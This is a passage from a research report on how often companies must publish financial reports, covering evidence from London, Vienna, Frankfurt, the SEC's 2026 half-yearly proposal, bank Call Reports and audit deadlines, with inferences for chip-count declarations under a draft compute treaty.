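Bornemann and colleagues count the six companies in the last row as having ended quarterly reporting, although even they still released some information. Nineteen companies reduced their reports between 2018 and 2020, and none expanded them.

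The researchers interviewed managers at 20 of the companies in mid-2022. Fourteen said they had asked their largest investors and analysts what they needed, or already knew from regular contact. None regarded small private investors as the main readers of the reports. Most said the reports cost little extra because their companies already prepared quarterly or even monthly accounts for internal use. Three thought the quarterly routine kept staff in practice and saved time on the annual report. Companies controlled by insiders or a few large shareholders, who can ask management directly, were more likely to stop reporting quarterly, and those with many foreign shareholders were less likely to.

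Bornemann and colleagues measured the effect on liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade the shares. One measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which investors can sell a share and the higher price at which they can buy it. Dealers widen it when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. Leaving out the notes had no measurable effect on liquidity. Ending quarterly reports widened the spread by 10.2 percent, so a spread of 1 percent of the share price would become about 1.1 percent. The results were similar for companies that kept a report but cut it drastically. As in the UK, analysts' forecasts did not get worse.

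These liquidity results come from only six companies that stopped and seven that made drastic cuts, with some companies in both groups. The companies also chose whether to make these changes. The researchers corrected statistically for the differences they could observe between companies, but acknowledge that others may remain. The findings on what companies published are more reliable because they come from a simple count of all 35.

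A similar change in Frankfurt provides a larger sample. From 2015, the exchange's top segment, the Prime Standard, required only a descriptive quarterly statement instead of a full report. Oxford Law Blogs' *Disclosure Deregulation of Quarterly Reporting* (2021), by Vanessa Behrmann, Lars Hornuf and Jochen Zimmermann, reports that 44 percent of companies still published full reports in 2016 and only 24 percent in 2019. Behrmann, Hornuf and Zimmermann suspect that many companies waited to see how the first to cut back fared. Because full reports had been compulsory before the change, a study that stopped in 2016 would have missed about a quarter of the decline.

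The German researchers also found that companies with thinner reports had lower market values and larger differences in what their investors knew. Their accounts of which companies were hurt differ. They named second-tier shares and companies with little press coverage in the 2021 summary, but in the journal version, as TU Dresden (2024) describes it, they found that first-tier shares suffered most. The finding that full reports declined is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about which companies need them.

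### Setting the interval does not set the content

In all three markets, many companies disclosed less once the rules allowed it. The UK required quarterly reports but specified almost nothing about their content. Every company published a report, but fewer disclosed sales and earnings than before the rule. Vienna kept its quarterly rule for three years while relaxing the content requirements, and about a third of companies dropped the notes. None of them dropped the accounts themselves until the quarterly rule had ended. A mandate can set the number of reports, but it doesn't determine what companies disclose unless it also specifies the content.

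For compute declarations, this suggests that a duty to "report compute every three months" would be too vague. This is an inference from company reports, and compute holders might behave differently. A declaration is mostly a list of numbers, so a missing chip count would be more obvious than a missing profit figure in five pages of prose. But investors can sell their shares if a company tells them too little, while a compute holder with commercial or military secrets might be glad to disclose the minimum.

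Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids most of the British problem by naming the items a state must register. But it asks for serial numbers only where they are available, so a holder that kept poor records could omit them and still comply. Drafters could instead require serial numbers for every chip delivered after the agreement takes effect, and a written explanation for any older chip without one.

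## What does each additional report cost?

Managers in London and Vienna told researchers that another quarterly report cost them little, but the SEC's 2026 proposal depends on substantial savings. In its economic analysis, the SEC estimates that an average company spends about $110,000 on each Form 10-Q, or $330,000 a year on three. One Form 10-S would cost $132,000, so switching would save $198,000 a year.

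### Where the $110,000 comes from

The SEC assumes that each 10-Q takes a company's staff about 135 hours at $616 an hour, or about $83,000, plus another $27,000 for outside professionals. The hourly rate blends the rates for accountants, lawyers and managers, and includes overheads. The hours come from the estimates the SEC keeps updated under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to state how much work their forms create. For Form 10-S, the SEC multiplies both the hours and the outside costs by 1.2. No company has filed a 10-S, so nobody can yet check that multiplier.

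Companies' own estimates vary enormously. Nasdaq's 2019 survey asked how many hours and how much money they spent on quarterly reporting each quarter.

| Per quarter | SEC estimate | Survey median | Survey average | Survey maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 135 | 300 | 853 | 20,000 |
| Cost in 2025 dollars | $110,000 | $95,600 | $426,700 | $8.9 million |

The SEC's cost estimate is close to the median in Nasdaq's survey, but the match may be a coincidence. The survey's question about money gave outside lawyers and vendors as examples, so some companies may have left out the cost of their own staff. At the SEC's hourly rate, 300 hours of staff time would cost about $185,000 before any outside bills. But the companies chose to answer a survey about a burden they might want removed, which gave them a reason to estimate high.

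### A fixed part and a monthly part

The SEC's two figures imply a split between costs that arise with every report and costs that grow with the period it covers. A 10-Q covers three months and a 10-S six:

fixed part + 3 × monthly part = $110,000

fixed part + 6 × monthly part = $132,000

The three extra months add $22,000, or about $7,300 a month, which leaves a fixed part of $88,000. Covering twelve months then costs:

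| Reports a year | Fixed parts | Monthly parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $176,000 | $88,000 | $264,000 |
| 4 | $352,000 | $88,000 | $440,000 |
| 12 | $1,056,000 | $88,000 | $1,144,000 |

The table counts every report as an interim one and leaves out the extra cost of an annual audit. Moving from two reports to four adds $176,000 a year, slightly less than the SEC's figure of $198,000 for the saving. The figures differ because three 10-Qs cover nine months and one 10-S covers six, and the SEC does not add the cost of the remaining three months to the annual report.

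These figures are calculated from the SEC's assumptions, not measured, and they depend heavily on how much a 10-S is assumed to cost relative to a 10-Q. If a 10-S cost 1.5 times as much as a 10-Q, the fixed part would fall to $55,000. If it cost twice as much, there would be no fixed part, and reporting more often would cost nothing extra. The monthly row is the least reliable, because a company reporting monthly would probably automate much of the work.

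Auditors' fees give some independent evidence that part of the cost of each report is fixed. In Canada, where companies can choose whether to have interim reports reviewed, Jean Bédard and Lucie Courteau (2015) found that audit fees were 18 percent higher at companies that did. The SEC divides that 18 percent among three reviews and concludes that dropping two would save about 12 percent of the cost of an annual audit, unless the auditor had to do some of the dropped work later in the year.

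Keren Bar-Hava (2021) studied small companies on the Tel Aviv stock exchange that switched from quarterly to half-yearly reports. Their auditors' hours fell by 19.8 percent and audit fees fell by 16 percent. The companies still had to account for the same twelve months, so the drop suggests that each report required some work of its own. But these companies chose to switch, perhaps because they expected to save more than others would, and audit fees are only part of the cost of reporting.

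### Costs that remain without the report

A company that stops filing 10-Qs may still need quarterly figures, because loan agreements often require them and many companies would go on announcing quarterly results. Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) points out that such a company would still have to close its books every quarter, which means settling all entries for the period so that it can calculate a profit. Its managers would still have to spend time on the work, and it might keep paying for legal and auditor review. In *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026) expect only a limited effect on costs at the many companies that owe quarterly figures to lenders or to regulators other than the SEC.

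The SEC accepts that companies that voluntarily keep publishing quarterly figures would save less, but it applies the full $198,000 saving to every company that switches. Its estimate also leaves out one-time costs such as changing procedures and renegotiating loans.

The cost of each compute declaration would therefore depend partly on whether the holder already tracks its chips. A company that keeps a reliable inventory for its own operations would pay mainly to check, approve and send the list, while one without an inventory would also pay for the count. This is an inference from company accounts, and nobody has measured either cost for chips.

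### From one company to $394 million

To get a national total, the SEC assumes that 20 percent of the 5,976 companies that must file 10-Qs, or 1,195, would switch. Each would avoid $330,000 a year in 10-Q costs, for a total of $394 million. They would spend $158 million a year on Forms 10-S, and filers would spend another $1 million deciding whether to tick the new box on various forms. The net saving would be about $236 million a year.

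In their July 2026 analysis, Alquist and Lewis object that the 20 percent has little support. They wrote it for the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and other investors who use these reports. They trace the assumption to companies' support for half-yearly reporting in the Nasdaq survey, and contrast it with the 9 percent of British companies that stopped reporting quarterly when they could. They also criticize the SEC for not showing how its totals change with the number of companies that switch. The SEC's own unit costs give these results:

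| Share of companies switching | Companies | Avoided 10-Q costs | New costs | Net saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | $99 million | $41 million | $58 million |
| 9% | 538 | $178 million | $72 million | $105 million |
| 20% | 1,195 | $394 million | $159 million | $236 million |
| 40% | 2,390 | $789 million | $317 million | $472 million |

Alquist and Lewis are right that the total depends on a weakly supported guess, but the British figure can't directly replace it. The British figure counts companies that stopped quarterly reporting altogether, while the SEC's 20 percent includes companies that would drop the 10-Q but keep announcing quarterly results. British quarterly statements also contained much less than a 10-Q, so companies saved less by stopping.

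Their second objection is that the SEC counted only the cost of paperwork. Investors who know less about a company may demand a higher return for holding its shares, which makes the shares worth less today. Alquist and Lewis estimated this effect with a standard valuation model, which adds a company's book value to the present value of its expected profits above the return that shareholders require. They raised that return by 5 basis points (0.05 percentage points) and scaled the result to 20 percent of the market. The estimated loss to shareholders was between $94 billion and $177 billion, depending on how they estimated the initial required return.

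By comparison, the SEC's net savings are worth $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion over ten years. In the more cautious version of the model, a rise of about a tenth of a basis point would cancel them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the losses in the model last forever, but even savings that lasted forever would be worth only about $3 billion to $8 billion at the SEC's discount rates. The weak point is the 5 basis points, which Alquist and Lewis chose as an illustration, not a forecast. Their calculation shows that the cost the SEC left out could be far larger than the savings, but not that it would be.

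Neither dispute matters much for compute declarations. Compute holders would have to report, so there would be no take-up to estimate, and confidential declarations would not inform shareholders. The cost per report is a more useful figure.

### Why small reporters pay more for their size

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. Three 10-Qs at the SEC's average price would cost a company with $10 million in annual sales 3.3 percent of its revenue, but a company with $10 billion only 0.0033 percent. About half of the companies in the SEC's count are "smaller reporting companies", which may omit some items from their reports.

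In practice the gap is narrower than this example suggests. Small companies have fewer operations to gather figures from, and the high average in the Nasdaq survey shows that some companies spend many times the typical amount. The survey did not give respondents' sizes, so we can't tell from it how quickly costs rise with size. Compulsory quarterly reporting was found to lower the value of small companies in Singapore, which is at least consistent with a heavier burden on them.

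Small companies would also keep more of the saving. They publish an earnings release alongside only 56 percent of their 10-Qs, compared with over 90 percent for larger companies, so more of them could stop preparing quarterly figures for the public. Their investors would then have less information. Bloomberg told the SEC in 2016 that quarterly reports matter at least as much for small companies, because fewer analysts follow them and problems can go unnoticed for longer.

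The same pattern could be extreme for compute. The threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is 16 H100s, or about $500,000 worth of chips. If four declarations a year cost $440,000, a holder just above that threshold would spend nearly as much on reporting each year as its chips cost. A holder of 100,000 H100s would spend about 0.014 percent of the price of its chips each year. A chip list should cost much less than a set of reviewed accounts, so these dollar amounts are likely too high for compute declarations. But if declarations have a substantial fixed cost, a higher threshold or a simpler form would help small holders more than a slightly longer interval would.

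### Shorter returns for smaller banks

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has suggested slimming down the 10-Q, according to Governance Intelligence. American bank regulators tried something similar with their own quarterly form in 2019.

Nearly all American banks send regulators a quarterly return known as the Call Report, which covers their loans, deposits, capital and income. A 2018 law told the regulators to shorten the first- and third-quarter returns for smaller banks. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Reduced Reporting for Covered Depository Institutions* (2019) carried out that law. (The OCC supervises national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits.) The asset limit for using the shortest version of the return rose from $1 billion to $5 billion, for banks that had no foreign offices and met some other conditions.

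The regulators also stopped collecting 502 items, about 37 percent of those on the June 2018 form, on that version in the first and third quarters. Banks still had to report them in June and December. The items included details of how risky a bank's assets were and of its income from managing other people's money. Basic figures stayed quarterly, partly because the law requires some of them and the FDIC uses them to set insurance premiums.

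| Banks | Estimated hours per return before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already using the shortest version | 40.11 | 39.08 | 1.03 hours (2.6%) |
| Newly allowed to use it | 63.69 | 50.96 | 12.73 hours (20%) |

The first group saved very little time, considering how many items it could leave out. Even if all of the saving came from the two shortened returns, it would be only about two hours each. The regulators acknowledged that many of the items did not apply to every bank, and a bank saves no time by leaving out a line it never filled in. Banks also still had to report their total risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones, so they still needed the components they no longer had to list. The second group saved more because it moved to a form with hundreds fewer items in every quarter. All of these hours are regulators' estimates from 2019,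 not measured times.

Some commenters thought the change could backfire. One warned that banks would make more errors if they reconciled the data only twice a year. Analysts said they would have to ask banks directly for the missing information, which would shift some of the work to those requests. The regulators replied that banks could keep sending the items every quarter.

A separate proposal from the same year would have let qualifying small banks use a simpler measure of capital and skip the risk-weighting calculation. The regulators estimated that this would save 6.12 hours per return, about six times as much as collecting the 502 items half as often. This suggests that more of the work came from the calculation than from how often banks reported those items.

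Drafters of a compute agreement could run into the same problem. If they asked for a total chip count every quarter and a breakdown by site every six months, a holder that gets its total by adding up its sites would still have to count every site each quarter. Reporting the breakdown less often would save it little more than the time needed to copy the site counts into the form.

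## Are quarterly figures less accurate than annual ones?

Quarterly profit figures contain more estimates than annual ones, and outside accountants check them less closely. Companies correct many of these estimates at the end of the year, and the corrections usually reduce profit. But companies that report half-yearly show the same pattern, so it isn't clear that reporting every three months causes the errors. The evidence that short filing deadlines reduce accuracy is stronger. When American companies had to file their annual reports sooner, the accounts of some smaller companies became less reliable, at least for a while.

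### How a company closes its books

Suppose a company that makes water pumps ends its first quarter on March 31 and has 40 days to file its 10-Q. Its accountants first decide which transactions belong to the quarter, a step called the cut-off. If the company counts a pump as sold when it ships, a pump that shipped on March 31 belongs to the first quarter and one that shipped on April 1 belongs to the second. Costs are harder to place, because a supplier may not send the bill for a March delivery until late April. Until the bill arrives, the accountants record an estimated cost, called an accrual.

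The next step is reconciliation. The accountants compare the company's records with other evidence, such as bank statements, and investigate any differences. If time is short, they may look into the large differences and leave the small ones for later.

Some amounts are still unknown, so the accountants estimate how many customers will fail to pay, how many pumps will come back under warranty, what the unsold pumps are worth and how much tax the company will owe. Managers compare the draft accounts with the budget and with the same quarter of the previous year, and an outside accountant carries out the review.

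Finally, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report and have to consider whether the company's controls are good enough. Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* reproduces a letter in which SEC staff questioned a company that had corrected an old error in a 10-Q and called it immaterial. The staff pointed out that a company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to stop a large error in interim or annual statements, even if no such error has occurred.

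The year-end close follows the same steps, but a large company has 60 days instead of 40, and the auditor tests the records. *Benefits and Costs of Auditor's Assurance* (Bédard and Courteau, 2013), an earlier version of the Canadian study of review fees, says interim figures carry a higher risk of error because there is less time to prepare them, they contain more estimates, and some of those estimates depend on what happens in the rest of the year.

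A longer filing lag would help with the first problem but do little for the last. An extra month would let the pump company's accountants finish their reconciliations, but they still wouldn't know in June what the company would earn by December.

### What the rules let companies estimate

Under ASC 270, the section of the US accounting standards on interim accounts, companies should treat each quarter "primarily as an integral part of an annual period" instead of as a period of its own. *The Fourth-Quarter Earnings Effect* (Binz and Kapons, 2025) explains that, in practice, companies must calculate quarterly revenue the same way as at year-end but have much more freedom with costs.

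Inventory is the simplest example. At year-end the pump company counts its unsold pumps, but during the year it may use its usual profit margin to estimate the cost of the pumps it has sold. Suppose it begins the quarter with $5 million of pumps, makes another $7 million worth and sells some for $10 million. If pumps usually cost 60 percent of their selling price, it records a cost of $6 million and assumes that $6 million of pumps remain. If only $5.5 million of pumps are actually left, perhaps because of theft or damage, the quarter's profit is $500,000 too high. The company may not find out until it counts in December.

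A compute holder could make the same mistake by adding deliveries to its last chip count and subtracting recorded disposals. Any chips lost without a record would stay in its declarations until someone next counted the chips. This is an inference from inventory accounting, but it suggests that a declaration should give the date of the last physical count.

Other costs need a forecast for the whole year. If customers earn a discount by buying enough pumps over the year, the company has to estimate in March how many they will have bought by December. It also forecasts bonuses and bad debts and spreads them over the quarters. It may spread the cost of an advertising campaign over later quarters of the same year if those quarters clearly benefit from it. It can ignore some falls in the value of its inventory if it reasonably expects the value to recover before the year ends.

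Tax works in a similar way. Each quarter, managers estimate the tax rate for the full year, apply it to the year's profit so far, and subtract the tax recorded in earlier quarters. In this invented example, the company earns $100 million before tax every quarter, and its true rate for the year turns out to be 20 percent.

| Quarter | Estimated rate for the year | Tax on profit so far | Tax recorded this quarter |
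|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | $25 million | $25 million |
| Second | 22% | $44 million | $19 million |
| Third | 22% | $66 million | $22 million |
| Fourth | 20% (actual) | $80 million | $14 million |

The annual total is right, but none of the quarterly figures equals the $20 million that an even split would give. The fourth quarter looks unusually good because it includes the correction of earlier overestimates. Most other corrections make the fourth quarter look worse.

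### Corrections at year-end

Binz and Kapons studied American companies from 1989 to 2023, excluding financial companies and utilities. Their sample includes many small companies that lose money, so the average company made a loss of about 10.5 percent of its assets in each of the first three quarters and 15.4 percent in the fourth. They report this larger loss as a 47.4 percent drop in earnings. The median company also did worse in the fourth quarter, with a loss of 0.7 percent of assets compared with about 0.2 percent in earlier quarters.

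A bad season could produce such a pattern if most companies ended their year at the same time. Most end it in December, but some choose other months, so the researchers could compare companies in the same industry and the same month when one was in its fourth quarter and another was not. The difference was larger in this comparison. Sales and cash flow were higher in fourth quarters, but recorded costs rose by more. The largest part of the difference came from accounting estimates, including higher costs for bad debts, warranties and inventory write-downs.

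The most likely explanation is that many companies underestimate their costs during the year and correct them before the audit. Several results fit this. The effect was statistically undetectable in companies with a high proportion of controllers, the staff who track costs and budgets. It was more than five times as large in companies that had disclosed serious weaknesses in their financial controls as in others. It was also 13.9 percent of assets in the smallest 25 percent of companies, compared with 0.5 percent in the largest 25 percent.

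The evidence against other explanations is less decisive. Auditors might push companies to record more costs at year-end because auditors face greater legal liability for an audit than for a review. Binz and Kapons argue that, if so, the effect should have weakened after quarterly reviews became compulsory in March 2000, but it grew stronger. However, their test covers only 1998 to 2001, and the technology crash that began in 2000 may have led to unusually large year-end write-offs. They also acknowledge that companies with weak record-keeping may differ in other ways that affect their costs.

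Managers may also shift profit between quarters on purpose. Das, Shroff and Zhang (2009), in *Quarterly earnings patterns and earnings management*, looked for companies whose results changed direction in the fourth quarter, such as those that earned less than a year earlier in the interim quarters and then more in the last. According to *Does the Market See through Seasonal Quarterly Earnings Patterns?*, they found that these companies had more of the usual signs of manipulated earnings than similar companies without a reversal.

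A reversal alone doesn't show whether a company was correcting its figures or manipulating them. *Implications of the integral approach and earnings management* points out that both would make fourth-quarter earnings more volatile. *A Test of Income Smoothing Using Pseudo Fiscal Years* tried to tell them apart by combining four consecutive quarters into artificial years, such as July to June for a company whose real year ends in December. It compared how much earnings varied between artificial years with how much they varied between real ones, and concluded that companies made some fourth-quarter entries to smooth the real year's result. So Binz and Kapons's explanation probably accounts for only part of the year-end changes.

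Corrections within a year also differ from restatements, in which a company admits that accounts it has already published were wrong, because an estimate can be reasonable in April and still turn out too low. Bédard and Courteau cite a study by Marlene Plumlee and Teri Yohn of 3,744 restatements of annual and quarterly accounts from 2003 to 2006. It attributed 57 percent to company errors and only 3 percent to intentional manipulation. These figures do not show whether quarterly accounts contained more errors than annual ones.

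### Would half-yearly figures be more accurate?

Reporting less often would not eliminate year-end corrections, though they are often taken as an argument against quarterly reporting. Suppose the pump company's true warranty costs are $10 million a quarter, but it records only $9 million in each of the first three. It corrects the total in December, so the fourth quarter shows $13 million. If it made the same mistake while reporting half-yearly, it would record $18 million in the first half, still 10 percent too low, and $22 million in the second.

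Half-yearly reporters do show this pattern. Binz and Kapons studied 441,547 half-year observations from companies outside the United States between 2000 and 2024 and found that earnings were lower in the second half of the financial year than in the first. They found the same in Japan, the UK and Australia separately. They did not test whether the corrections were smaller than those of comparable quarterly reporters, so their results do not show which interval gives the more accurate interim figure.

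Tax estimates provide a rough comparison. Comprix, Mills and Schmidt (2010), in *Bias in Quarterly Estimates of Annual Effective Tax Rates and Earnings Management*, examined 26,418 company-years from 1987 to 2008. They left out companies with losses because a tax rate on a loss is hard to interpret. Managers' estimates of the annual rate came closer to the final figure as the year went on:

| Estimate made after | Average estimated rate | Gap from the final average of 34.89% |
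|---|---|---|
| Three months | 35.40% | 0.51 percentage points |
| Six months | 35.29% | 0.40 percentage points |
| Nine months | 35.15% | 0.26 percentage points |

With half-yearly reporting, only the six-month estimate would remain. Its gap of 0.40 points is almost the same as the 0.39 average of all three. A company that stopped reporting quarterly would drop both its least and its most accurate estimates. These gaps are average biases, and individual companies' errors could be much larger because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the average.

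The bias is small. For a company with $100 million in pretax profit, the gap after three months is $510,000 of tax, or about 0.8 percent of profit after tax. The published version of the tax study reports the same upward bias. Comprix and colleagues suspect that managers overestimate the rate so they can lower it later, and found that increases were more likely to reverse when a company would otherwise have missed analysts' profit forecasts. *Determinants and Consequences of Intra-year Error in Annual Effective Tax Rate Estimates* found both honest errors, which were related to how predictable the business was, and errors related to managers' incentives.

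For profit and tax, then, how much of the year has passed seems to matter more than the length of the period covered. A nine-month tax estimate is better than a six-month one because only three months remain uncertain. But the number of chips in a building on March 31 doesn't depend on how many arrive in October, so in a compute declaration this source of error would mainly affect planned additions.

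### When companies have less time to file

A 10-Q covers a shorter period than an annual report, is due sooner after that period ends and is checked less thoroughly, so simply comparing their errors can't show which of these differences matters. The SEC provided a better test of how the lag affects errors when it shortened the deadline for annual reports, which still covered a full year. From the end of 2003, "accelerated filers", broadly companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors, had 75 days to file instead of 90. Three years later the deadline fell to 60 days for the largest, those with at least $700 million.

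Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that earnings quality fell after the deadlines changed, but only where the auditor actually finished in fewer days. Companies that already filed early enough were a useful comparison because the same rule applied to them without reducing their time. Quality fell more at smaller accelerated filers and after the first change. The researchers also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said time pressure made it hard to obtain and check complicated valuations, such as those of pensions, and to settle disagreements over corrections.

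Boland, Bronson and Hogan (2015), in *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality*, looked for misstatements that began just after a rule change. This is sensible because an error can affect the accounts for years after its cause has gone. They found that new misstatements became more likely at smaller accelerated filers after the filing deadline moved to 75 days. The largest companies had no such increase when their deadline moved to 75 days or to 60. Misstatements at the smaller companies became less frequent again after new rules required those companies to test and report on their internal controls.

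That decline makes the results more useful to someone designing a deadline, but also harder to interpret. Companies may have got used to the shorter deadline, or the new control rules may have helped. Those rules arrived soon after the first deadline change and gave companies and auditors extra work, so researchers cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes.

Faster reports can also be more useful even if they are slightly less accurate. Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, measured how strongly the stock market reacted to annual reports. The reaction weakened for smaller companies when their filing deadline was cut from 90 to 75 days. For larger companies, it did not change significantly at 75 days and grew stronger at 60. Market reaction is an indirect measure of accuracy, since investors also respond to how new the information is.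 But as Boland and colleagues also found, the smaller companies had more trouble with the first cut than the larger ones had with either.

Other findings seem at first to contradict the idea that haste causes errors. Audit Analytics' *Are Lengthy Audit Report Lags a Warning Signal?* describes research in which companies with unusually slow audits were more likely to restate their accounts later. *10-K Speed* found that companies that filed their annual reports faster made more accurate profit forecasts. Binz and Kapons detected no fourth-quarter effect among companies that announced their results soonest.

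These studies compare companies that are fast with companies that are slow, whereas the deadline studies look at companies that had to speed up. A company with good records can file early, and one that has discovered a problem may file late. Neither fact tells us what would happen if the slow company had 15 fewer days. For the same reason, the long deadlines of the smallest companies have not made their accounts reliable. They still have 90 days for the annual report, but according to *Restatements* (2025), an article on data from Audit Analytics, they disclose more restatements than any other group. (Their total for 2021 was exceptionally high because of corrections by SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a private business.)

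*Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and SOX Section 404 Affect the Timeliness of 10-K Filings?* (Impink et al., 2012) found no change in how often companies filed their annual reports late after the deadlines were shortened, although about half of the companies that disclosed weak controls were late. If compute holders behaved similarly, punctual declarations wouldn't show that the deadline gave them enough time to count accurately, so a treaty body would have to check the counts.

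Shorter deadlines can also delay other companies' audits, because auditors work for several companies at once. *Unexpected Consequences* (Dong, Tate and Xu, 2020) found that small companies whose own deadlines had not changed had longer audits if their auditor had many clients with the new deadline. Inspectors checking many compute declarations within the same few weeks might face a similar problem, which a drafter could reduce by allowing more time for the checks without changing the reference date.

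The deadline studies concern annual accounts, and nobody has shown that the same number of days would matter for a quarterly report or a chip list. Still, they are a reason to find out how long preparers currently take before setting a lag. The SEC's half-yearly proposal would give companies 40 days to close six months of accounts instead of three months, so a longer interval could increase the time pressure on each report. PLI, a legal training organization, describes a separate SEC proposal that would give some small companies longer deadlines for both annual and quarterly reports. If adopted, it could provide new evidence on lag, but it would also exempt many companies from an auditor's report on their internal controls. That would again make it hard to separate the effect of more time from the effect of less checking.

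### Do interim checks make the annual figures better?

More frequent reporting could improve accuracy if it leads people to find mistakes earlier. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have studied three different interim checks: reviews of quarterly figures, full audits of half-yearly figures, and work on the annual audit that the auditor does before year-end.

American auditors once reviewed large companies' quarterly figures mostly at the end of the year. Bédard and Courteau cite earlier studies which found that companies reviewed each quarter recorded unusual adjustments sooner than those reviewed late, and that investors responded more strongly to their earnings. In their own Canadian sample from 2004 and 2005, Bédard and Courteau found no difference in earnings quality between companies that had quarterly reviews and companies that had none. This held for both interim and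 fourth-quarter figures and across several measures. They caution that their methods may have missed a real benefit, but there is no sign of a large one, and the reviews came with an 18 percent increase in audit fees.

Full audits seem to do more. In China, some companies have their half-year reports audited, either by choice or because they plan certain transactions, such as paying a dividend. *An examination of the association between interim audits and final audits* (Lin and Yen, 2023) covers 19,206 annual reports from 2007 to 2016, about 6 percent of which followed an audited half-year report. After adjustment for size, debt, profitability and other characteristics, the odds that a company would have to restate its annual report were about two-thirds lower if it had an interim audit. If the chance of a restatement were 3.5 percent without an interim audit, it would be about 1.2 percent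 with one. The annual audit also finished about five days sooner on average.

Companies that choose an interim audit may already keep better records, so the audit may not explain all of the difference. Lin and Yen tried to correct for this and also followed companies that changed their practice. Companies that stopped having interim audits had significantly more restatements and slower annual audits that year, while those that started had no significant improvement at first. Lin and Yen suggest that the benefits take time to appear. A company might also stop its interim audits because it is already in difficulty, which could explain the worse results among those that stopped.

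Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2021), in *Archival Evidence on the Audit Process*, used internal records from a global accounting firm to measure how much of the annual audit took place before year-end. When auditors did more of the work early, companies were less likely to file late or to have serious control weaknesses at year-end, apparently because they had time to fix the weaknesses. The audits took fewer hours in total but cost more. Misstatements were no less likely on average, although audit quality improved when senior staff (managers and partners) were closely involved in the early work.

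Alquist and Lewis use these results to argue that fewer interim reviews could delay the discovery of problems in annual accounts. That is possible, but Christensen and colleagues measured when auditors worked, not how many reports the company published. An auditor can test a company's records in August whether or not a 10-Q is due. Similarly, inspectors could visit a compute holder between declarations and ask it to correct its records before the next one.

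Accuracy may also depend on whether figures are checked before they are published. In an experiment reported in *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion*, audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend a correction if the company had already announced its earnings, apparently because they felt pressure to adopt management's goals. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, was actively involved in accounting questions and contacted the auditors on its own initiative. An inspector might be similarly reluctant to correct a chip count that a government had already announced, although the experiment did not test that.

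## What is lost when reports come less often?

Managers can see their company's sales every day, while most investors must wait for its next report. Some investors pay for their own research in the meantime, which puts them ahead of the rest. Economists call such differences in knowledge "information asymmetry". A longer reporting interval gives better-informed people more time to profit at others' expense. Most studies find this cost but disagree about its size, and the largest estimates come from the 1950s and 1960s, when investors had fewer other sources.

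### The gap grows until the next report

When some traders know more than others, dealers widen the bid-ask spread. A new report gives everybody the same figures, and the spread can narrow again.

Stoumbos (2023), in *The Growth of Information Asymmetry Between Earnings Announcements*, found that spreads typically widen by 3.1 percent between one earnings announcement and the next. On a spread of 10 cents, that is about a third of a cent. The widening is gradual, so a longer interval lets spreads grow further. If they widened only in the last days before an announcement, while traders tried to guess the result, fewer announcements would mean fewer such periods.

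Suppose a quarterly reporter's spread widens steadily by 3.1 percent over three months and then returns to where it started. Its average is 1.55 percent above its lowest point. If it kept widening at the same rate for six months, the average would be 3.1 percent above that point, so doubling the interval would raise the average spread by about 1.5 percent. Stoumbos's estimate is similar, an average reduction of 1.6 percent for European companies that switched to quarterly reporting. The increase in Vienna was much larger, but it came from only six companies.

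Some theories predict that more frequent reports widen the information gap, as Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) describe in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity*. Every announcement is a chance to profit from knowing the result early, so more announcements give skilled investors more reason to do private research. Companies that have to report more often may also volunteer less information at other times.

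### More reports before 1970

Fu and colleagues tested these theories on 7,654 company-years of data from American companies between 1951 and 1973, when reporting intervals still varied. Between 1955 and 1969 the SEC required only half-yearly reports, but 87 percent of the companies in the sample reported quarterly.

The researchers looked at bid-ask spreads, how far trading moved the share price, and the cost of equity, which is the return investors require for holding a company's shares. The cost of equity averaged 8.7 percent on one of their main measures, and it was 0.63 percentage points lower for each additional report per year, after adjustment for company size and other characteristics.

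They also matched companies that began reporting more often with companies of similar size in the same industry that did not, and followed both for three years before and after the change. Compared with the matched companies, the cost of equity fell by 1.22 points more at companies that chose to report more often and by 1.28 points more at those the SEC forced to. Most had gone from two reports to four, so these results agree with the estimate of 0.63 points per report. Spreads also narrowed in both groups.

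These effects are very large. A change of 1.28 points is about 25 times the 5 basis points that Alquist and Lewis used to illustrate the possible cost of the SEC's 2026 proposal. They suggest using the older estimates to set bounds on that cost, but the bounds would be unreliable. Investors in 1960 could not read filings online, and companies reported far fewer events between their accounts. Researchers also could not observe the cost of equity directly, so they had to infer it, mostly from share returns. And once a rule applied to every company, they could compare the companies that changed mostly with those that had already chosen to report that often.

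The study also provides little evidence about companies that report less often, which the SEC now proposes to allow. Fu and colleagues found no clear effect on spreads or the cost of equity at 78 companies whose reporting frequency fell, but only five of them stayed at the lower frequency for the next three years. Many of the others probably only appeared to report less often, because they had changed their financial year or the researchers' index had missed a report.

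### Why volunteers gained more than companies that had to switch

In *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007) assembled the 28,824 company-years of records that Fu and colleagues later used. They asked how early in the year a company's share price moved to reflect that year's profit. If a good year eventually lifts a share from $50 to $60, the price might reach $58 by June or stay near $50 until the annual report. The earlier rise is more useful to investors, who would otherwise trade at a misleading price for months.

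Butler and colleagues compared how quickly share prices reflected earnings at quarterly and half-yearly reporters from 1951 to 1969. They found no significant difference overall, although quarterly reporters did better in the first few years. Prices reflected earnings sooner after companies switched voluntarily from half-yearly to quarterly reports, but companies that switched because of the SEC's rules had no significant improvement.

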